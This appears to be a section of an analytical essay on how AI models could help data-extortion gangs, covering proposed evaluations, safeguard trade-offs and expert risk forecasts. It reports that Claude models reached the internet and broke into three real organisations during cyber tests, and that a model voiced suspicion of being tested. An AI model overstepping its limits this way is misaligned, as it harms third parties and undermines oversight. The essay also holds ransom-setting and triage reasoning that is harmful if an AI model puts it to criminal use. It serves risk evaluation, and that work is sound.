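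Medicine has the same problem, and evaluators there have found a partial solution. McFadyen and colleagues used a benchmark called HealthBench, for which doctors wrote a list of criteria for each conversation. Good advice earns points and harmful advice loses them. A second model checks the answer against each criterion, and the final score is

score = points earned ÷ total of the positive points

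Ransom negotiators and forensic accountants could write similar lists for an invented company. A model might gain points for finding the current insurance policy and lose some for treating an expired one as valid. The grading model will sometimes be wrong, so people have to check its verdicts. Mamun and colleagues did this for one group of runs by comparing every verdict with the record of what the agent did.

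The hardest objection to such tests may be ethical. Using real stolen files would expose the victims a second time, sending threats to people who don't know about the experiment could harm them, and publishing a method that works could teach it to criminals. But the cyber tests that evaluators already run also carry risks. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how Claude models reached the internet during tests and broke into the systems of three real organisations. A model can sort invented files on a computer with no network connection, where it has nobody to attack. Such a test could still teach criminals, but evaluators could reduce that risk by publishing the scores and keeping the files and instructions private.

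### Testing triage on an invented company

A test of triage could use the archive of a fictional company. The test's creators would write the damaging documents, keep a list of them, and mix them with the kind of routine files a real business has. Reviewers who haven't seen the list should then read a random sample of the routine files, because some of those may be damaging too.

The archive needs many relevant files as well as many irrelevant ones. The Ransomware 3.0 prototype had ten sensitive files to find on each machine. If a model finds eight out of ten in a single run, its true recall could plausibly be from about 49% to 94%. If it finds 80 out of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%.

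The cost of running a model matters as much as its recall. McFadyen and colleagues showed that models often score higher when evaluators let them process more tokens, which are pieces of words. They recommend reporting scores at several token budgets, to show what criminals with little or a lot of money could do. In The Last Ones they allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Spread over the 700,717 files that FulcrumSec claimed to have taken from Novo Nordisk, that would be about 143 tokens per file, or roughly a hundred words, including the model's own output. A model on that budget would have to choose which files to open, much as a person does.

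To measure uplift, evaluators would also need people to search the same archive with ordinary search software instead of AI. Wan and colleagues ran this kind of trial for hacking, giving 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking networks, an hour on one challenge without AI and an hour on a similar one with Llama 3. The beginners completed 22% more phases with the model, but results varied so much that the difference could have been due to chance.

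Everyone in that trial worked without AI first, so practice could also explain some of the improvement. A trial of triage should randomly assign who gets the model and compare recall, precision, hours and cost. If people with the model find the same documents in a tenth of the time, that is substantial uplift even though recall hasn't changed.

One weakness of an invented archive is that a model may realise it is in a test. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 voiced that suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour outside tests harder to predict. Evaluators also need to distinguish what a model can't do from what it refuses to do. For its influence-campaign test, Anthropic used a version of Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training, which shows what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. A triage test would also need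 a model with reduced safety training.

### Testing prices against closed cases

A test of ransom pricing needs real cases, because an invented company has no real limit on what it would pay. Insurers and incident responders hold records of finished negotiations. Without moving the records off their own computers, they could remove the names, give a model the financial documents that the attackers had, and ask it to estimate the most the victim would have paid.

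The records don't show the most a victim would have paid either, but they narrow it down. Suppose a victim refused to pay $900,000 and later paid $400,000. Its limit was at least $400,000 and, unless it was bluffing, less than $900,000. An estimate of $300,000 is therefore too low, $1 million is almost certainly too high, and $600,000 might be right. If a victim never paid, the records give only an upper bound, and the victim may have been unwilling to pay any amount.

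Evaluators should also weigh errors by how much they would cost the criminal. If he asks this victim for $300,000, he gives up at least $100,000, but if he insists on $1 million, he probably gets nothing. An average error in dollars would not show this difference.

A test of ransom-setting should compare the model with accountants who see the same documents and with Conti's rule of 1% of revenue, which takes a minute to apply. If the model can't beat that rule, access to the victim's accounts hasn't helped it set a better ransom, even if it found all of them. The test should use unpublished cases, because many ransom negotiations are already online and may be in the model's training data.

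### Rating messages without sending them

Wan and colleagues also tried a method that could be used to test extortion messages. They had models play a phisher in conversations with another model that played the victim. Four people rated the phisher's persuasiveness from 1 to 5 in ten conversations per model, without knowing which model had written them. GPT-4 Turbo averaged 2.90, close to "intermediate", and the largest Llama 3 model averaged 2.62. A model also did the same rating, and its scores mostly matched theirs.

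None of the rated conversations had a human phisher, so the results rank the models but don't show whether any of them would help a criminal. For extortion, evaluators could ask experienced negotiators to rate messages about one invented company, written by models, by people working alone and by people using a model. Evaluators should count false statements separately, because a fluent message with a wrong figure may impress a rater but fail with a victim who knows the right one.

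Expert ratings still measure only what experts believe would work. An exercise could get closer to the real decision by having managers choose whether to pay in response to a threat they know is fictional. But they would probably spend pretend money more freely than their own company's.

### Whether safeguards can recognise an extortionist

If a developer found large uplift in such tests, refusals alone would be unlikely to block criminals without also blocking other users. The three models Lukošiūtė and Swanda tested complied with 64% to 81% of questions that stated a malicious purpose, and with 90% to 99% of those that asked for the same kinds of help in neutral terms. The researchers concluded that nobody could reliably classify such questions without knowing more about the person asking.

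Those questions were about hacking, which is a suspicious subject. Triage requests are harder to recognize as criminal because lawyers, auditors and people buying a company make similar ones.

Developers handle hacking by restricting whole types of task. Anthropic's safeguards on Claude Fable block exploit writing and penetration testing, which means breaking into a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Organisations that need this help can apply for a less restricted version. This works because few customers write exploits, though it still blocks some people it shouldn't. The revised safeguards for Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cyber requests in early testing, and Anthropic considers them as robust as before. If Anthropic restricted document analysis in the same way, it would have to vet every law firm and accountant that uses its models.

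Suppose that ten in every million requests to analyse company documents come from extortionists. A filter that blocks 90% of those requests and only 1% of the others would stop nine extortionists' requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so a person reviewing the blocked requests would find more than a thousand legitimate ones for each criminal one.

Misuse is easier to recognise when more of an account's activity is visible, as in the GTG-2002 case, where the same agent had taken part in the break-ins. Extortion messages are also easier to recognise than the sorting of stolen data, because few people have an honest reason to request a threat to publish a named company's files unless it pays by a deadline. The exceptions are mostly people who train negotiators or run security exercises.

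Safeguards therefore work best at stopping models from writing threats, the part of the job that a criminal can most easily do himself. He can't read 700,000 files in a week, but he could have an open model do it on his own computer, where the developer can't see what he is doing.

A developer trying to make a model more useful can also end up with one that refuses fewer malicious requests. In Anthropic's tests without the extra safeguards it applies in production, Claude Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and ambiguous security tasks more often than any other model tested, but it also refused malicious tasks least often.

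Evaluators could use the invented archive to measure this trade-off for extortion. They would give a model the same files several times and change only the circumstances. In one version a lawyer is preparing for a court case, in another the user gives no reason, and in a third the files come with signs of a break-in. Comparing the refusal rates would show whether the model's safeguards respond to evidence of a crime or merely to how a request is worded.

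## Expert forecasts and risk models of where AI helps attackers

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organisations on cyber threats, published a two-year forecast called *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. The NCSC predicted that AI would "almost certainly" make attacks on the UK more damaging, because attackers would be able to analyse stolen data faster and more effectively. "Almost certainly" is the strongest term on the probability scale that British government analysts use.

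The NCSC also rated how much AI would help at each stage of an attack. For organised crime groups it expected "minimal uplift" in writing malware and exploits and in moving through a network. It rated exfiltration two levels higher, apparently because thieves can use AI to summarise files and pick out the ones worth copying. The ratings end at exfiltration and don't cover setting a ransom or negotiating.

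Criminals did start using AI to analyse stolen data within the two years, as the GTG-2002 case showed in 2025. It is much less clear that this made attacks more damaging, since the payment rate in Coveware's data-only cases has not risen for long. The NCSC also expected attackers to train AI models on stolen data, but none of the cases described earlier involved this. The agency probably underestimated how much AI would help with break-ins. It expected almost no benefit for moving through networks, but GTG-2002's agent helped its operator do this.

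The NCSC's next forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025. By then the agency thought attackers were almost certainly already using AI to process stolen data. But it expected the most significant development to come from AI that finds software flaws and writes exploits for them. Attackers were already exploiting newly announced flaws within days, and the agency expected AI to shorten that time further.

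The NCSC also said that advanced attacks automated from start to finish were unlikely up to 2027. JADEPUFFER doesn't disprove this, because a person directed it and it botched the extortion. But the forecast now looks less likely to hold, because AI agents given a general goal did nearly all the work in some of the ShinyHunters cases, and Claude models broke into three real organisations during Anthropic's tests.

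### A formula for the harm from cyber attacks

SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage the risks of AI, led an attempt to replace such verbal forecasts with numbers. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built risk models of nine scenarios, from invoice fraud by an amateur to espionage by a leading state. Each model multiplies four factors:

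annual harm = attacking groups × attempts per group × probability of success × damage per successful attack

Their fullest example is double extortion against companies with revenue of $10 million to $50 million. They estimate that without AI, ten groups of about ten people each make 200 attempts a year. An attacker has to get through every step, from gaining access to encrypting the files, and multiplying the chances of all the steps gives each attempt a 6.4% chance of success. Each success costs the victim about $800,000, so the total harm is about $102 million a year.

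Most of that damage is the cost of recovery, about $650,000. The ransom adds only $165,000 on average, because 30% of victims pay and the average payment is $550,000. The $550,000 is a rough estimate that the researchers made by scaling up a typical payment of $106,000, using the gap between mean and median demands from an earlier survey.

The formula measures harm to victims, not criminals' income. If AI raised the payment rate from 30% to 40%, the gang's income would rise by a third, but damage per attack would rise only from $815,000 to $870,000, or about 7%. If AI instead raised the probability of a successful attack by a third, income and harm would both rise by a third. The two improvements would be worth the same to the gang, but the second would add far more to the model's estimate of harm.

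### Nine experts and a language model

To estimate the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues described tasks from Cybench and BountyBench and asked how each factor would change if attackers had a model that could solve those tasks. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they invited gave estimates for the small-company scenario, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again.

For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imagined experts, including a network defender and a malware analyst but no ransom negotiator or accountant. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

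The researchers also ran the language model on the small-company scenario to compare it with the human panel. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The experts expected a much larger rise in total harm than the model did, in some cases more than ten times as large. If the experts were right, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably too low.

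The AI available in late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios, and no single factor dominated. In the scenario closest to pure data extortion, one to three people buy stolen passwords, copy a company's files and threaten to publish them. AI produced one of the largest increases in the number of attacks in this scenario, but at 2025 capabilities it did not raise the attacks' chance of success.

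The report's summary names three stages of an attack where AI helps most: initial access, execution (running malicious code on the victim's machines) and impact. The detailed results add moving through the network and gaining higher privileges, but show no consistent pattern across scenarios. In the small-company scenario, "impact" means encrypting files and destroying backups, not extortion. The researchers estimated the chance of payment separately.

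The table gives the most likely values for that scenario. The figures with AI are the language model's.

| Factor | Without AI | AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Moving through the network | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Collecting data | 90% | 90% | 90% |
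| Victim pays | 30% | 34% | 30% |
| Payment from a victim who pays | $550,000 | about $627,000 | about $625,000 |

The published tables give a ransom of $165,000 without AI and $627,000 with it. The lower figure is an average that includes victims who pay nothing, while the higher one appears to cover only those who pay, so it is fairer to compare the $627,000 with $550,000.

These risk models could not have shown a large benefit from data triage, even if one exists. The row for collecting data does not change because nobody estimated a change. To save the experts' time, the researchers left out every step that already succeeded at least 85% of the time, including collection and exfiltration. The model also treats each step as either a success or a failure, so a gang that understands the files it collected scores the same as one that never opens them. Even perfect collection would raise the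 overall chance of success only from 6.4% to 7.1%.

### Can a hacking score predict a ransom?

Murray and colleagues used Cybench scores to estimate whether victims would pay and how much. They reasoned that strong encryption helps an attacker in negotiations, and some Cybench puzzles involve cryptography. They acknowledge that neither benchmark suits this purpose and that the size of the ransom is "likely not heavily correlated with either benchmark". Their reasoning about encryption also doesn't apply to extortionists who encrypt nothing.

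The nine experts disagreed about payment more than most of the other steps, and many found it hard to generalise from the benchmark. Some thought AI would find more valuable data to threaten victims with, or would help criminals negotiate in a foreign language. Others replied that companies follow a policy on whether to pay and can call on professional negotiators. Experts also pointed out that developers now train models heavily on technical problems, so a model that is much better at coding than its predecessors may be no better at writing.

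The experts were also divided on whether AI would raise ransoms. It might find crueller threats, such as harming a hospital's patients, that push payments up. But gangs already match their demands to a company's size, and a larger demand may simply put a small company out of business.

Forecasters can still learn something about payment from a hacking score when attackers encrypt files. A group that gets deeper into a network can destroy more backups, and victims without backups are more likely to pay. This reasoning doesn't apply to a thief who only copies files. A higher hacking score means he is more likely to get the files, but it is little help in predicting whether he can find the damaging ones or judge what the victim would pay. The payment estimates in the table barely change, but this is weak evidence that AI doesn't help with extortion, because the estimators had no relevant test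 results.

### The case that victims are already plentiful

Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl, writing for RUSI in 2026, argue that most cybercriminals stick with a method that makes money and change only when profits fall. When ransomware grew in the late 2010s, attackers used much the same techniques as banking malware from nearly a decade earlier, but they changed their business model. Gangs began targeting organisations instead of individuals, divided the work among specialists, took payment in cryptocurrency and built brands that victims would trust to keep a bargain.

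On this account, gangs do not run short of victims because so many organisations have weak security. A model such as Mythos may therefore reveal many new flaws without much changing the number of companies that gangs extort. Lyne and MacColl expect AI to matter first in helping gangs use stolen data, initially to pressure victims and later to sell the many files they have kept from old attacks. If analysing data for negotiations proves profitable, they think specialists may offer it to gangs as a service.

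They see little evidence of widespread adoption so far, and note that Black Basta's members used ChatGPT for routine jobs such as phishing, fixing code and checking stolen email addresses. *LLMs & Ransomware*, from the security company SentinelOne, similarly describes AI as speeding up ransomware operations without revolutionising them. This supports the idea that change will be gradual, but not the claim that it will come mainly after the break-in.

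There is little evidence for that claim. For AI in negotiations, RUSI relies on GuidePoint's report about FulcrumSec. Uren uses the same report to argue that sophisticated gangs use AI to negotiate. He also cites FulcrumSec's own claims to have used AI on data from Novo Nordisk and Avnet, and vx-underground's account of the Avnet dossier, but this extra evidence concerns the same group. For the resale of data, the evidence is Leak Bazaar's launch, and nobody has reported a completed sale there.

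GuidePoint's report also contains evidence against the RUSI argument. It treats access as the main short-term influence on ransomware income and attributes Akira's high revenue in 2025 largely to a single flaw.

Murray and colleagues agree that many small companies run unpatched software, but in their estimates without AI, a ten-person group making 200 attempts a year succeeds about 13 times and gets paid about four times. With roughly one new victim a month, ten people probably have time to read some of the files, and they would earn more if more of their attempts succeeded. These figures are assumptions about one kind of gang. A group like Cl0p, with over a thousand victims at once, has the opposite problem of too little time for each victim.

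RUSI's view that criminals innovate reluctantly can also support either side, because gangs could respond to falling payment rates by reading stolen files more carefully or by attacking more companies.

### The case for faster break-ins

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, argues in *Offense at Scale* that most organisations' defences depend on what it calls attacker scarcity. Sophisticated attacks have needed rare experts and a lot of time, which limited how many targets attackers could reach. Irregular says its own tests and other laboratories' results show models steadily improving at the work those experts do. The company has a commercial interest in such tests, but the NCSC reached a similar conclusion in 2025.

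*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies the same argument to labour more widely. It cites an earlier study in which people took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working exploit, and those who searched for flaws fell behind the field after about three years. Attackers also needed skilled people to choose targets and deceive employees. If AI can replace these skilled people, attackers could carry out far more attacks.

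Better hacking might also let gangs extort richer victims. The unlimited supply of victims that Lyne and MacColl describe consists of poorly protected organisations, while a large company with good defences may be out of reach for most gangs. Murray and colleagues assume that gangs seek an average of about $100,000 from small companies and $1 million from large ones. The large companies in the risk models have roughly 20 times the revenue of the small ones, and Dutch data on actual payments suggest that they would pay about three times as much, rather than ten times.

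Automated hacking has improved quickly in 2026. In tests by XBOW, a company that automates security testing, OpenAI's GPT-5 missed 40% of the vulnerabilities and GPT-5.5 missed 10%, according to CyberScoop. Newer models have since come out.

That improvement would matter most against well-protected companies. Suppose a careless company's website has five flaws, a careful company's has one, and a model misses each flaw independently of the others. GPT-5 would find at least one flaw at the careless company 99% of the time, so GPT-5.5 could hardly do better. At the careful company, the chance would rise from 60% to 90%. An attacker would still have to exploit the flaw, get past other defences and copy the data, and the miss rate does not cover those steps.

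The risk models give this argument little support. In the ransomware scenarios, AI increased the number of groups attacking small companies but hardly increased the number attacking large ones. Successful attacks on large companies rose modestly. But Claude supplied the estimates for large companies, and the researchers defined current AI partly by an agent that missed most of the flaws in the BountyBench benchmark. Their forecast may not apply well to attackers who use the models of late 2026.

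AI might also bring in new criminals. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC) argues that less skilled hackers can now, in theory, do work that several specialists used to share. Its example is FunkSec, an apparently low-skilled group that briefly became the most prolific ransomware actor in 2024. The security firm Check Point found that AI had generated much of FunkSec's code. But attacking many organisations does not guarantee an income. Some of the nine experts in the SaferAI-led study also thought the hardest barrier for newcomers was getting accepted by an established ransomware service, rather than a technical one. LockBit, for example, asked for a deposit of one bitcoin.

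### Observations that could settle the disagreement

Counting published cases won't show which side is right. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) notes that most reports describe the final harm but not the steps of the attack, so researchers can't tell at which stage AI helped. Even when the steps are known, both sides can cite the same case as evidence. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) cites GTG-2002 as an example of automated hacking, but the agent in that case also chose what to steal and how much to demand.

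It would be more useful to look for results that the two sides would not both expect.

| Observation | If breaking in is the main limit | If making money from data is the main limit |
|---|---|---|
| A new flaw gives gangs many more victims | Income rises roughly in proportion | Income rises much less, because gangs can't handle them all |
| AI gets better at hacking | Gangs extort larger and better-protected companies | The kinds of victim stay much the same |
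| AI gets better at reading files | Income from each victim changes little | Victims of data-only theft pay more often or pay more |
| Gangs cut staff as they adopt AI | They need fewer hackers per victim | They need fewer data analysts and negotiators per victim |

Past evidence on the first row is partial and mixed. Akira earned most when one flaw gave it access to many companies. When Cl0p's MOVEit thefts gave it thousands of victims, a far smaller share paid than after its first campaign, although the total number of payers probably rose. Akira encrypted files and Cl0p did not. Access may therefore be the main limit for gangs that encrypt, while gangs that only steal data may be limited more by how many victims they can handle.

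Prices for stolen access could provide another test. Members of the SaferAI-led panel said that eight brokers account for 80% of listings, and that ransomware operators buy access and assign the better-defended targets to their better affiliates. If AI is making hard targets easier to enter, access to large, well-protected companies should become cheaper relative to access to small ones. If both prices stay the same while gangs start paying for data analysis, the RUSI argument becomes more likely to be right.

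Some of this evidence may become harder to collect. SentinelOne expects the most capable gangs to run open models on their own computers by default. A break-in still leaves traces on the victim's network, but a gang can sort the stolen files entirely on its own computers. Investigators would then see more of how criminals use AI to break in than of how they use it afterwards, even if the later use earned them more.
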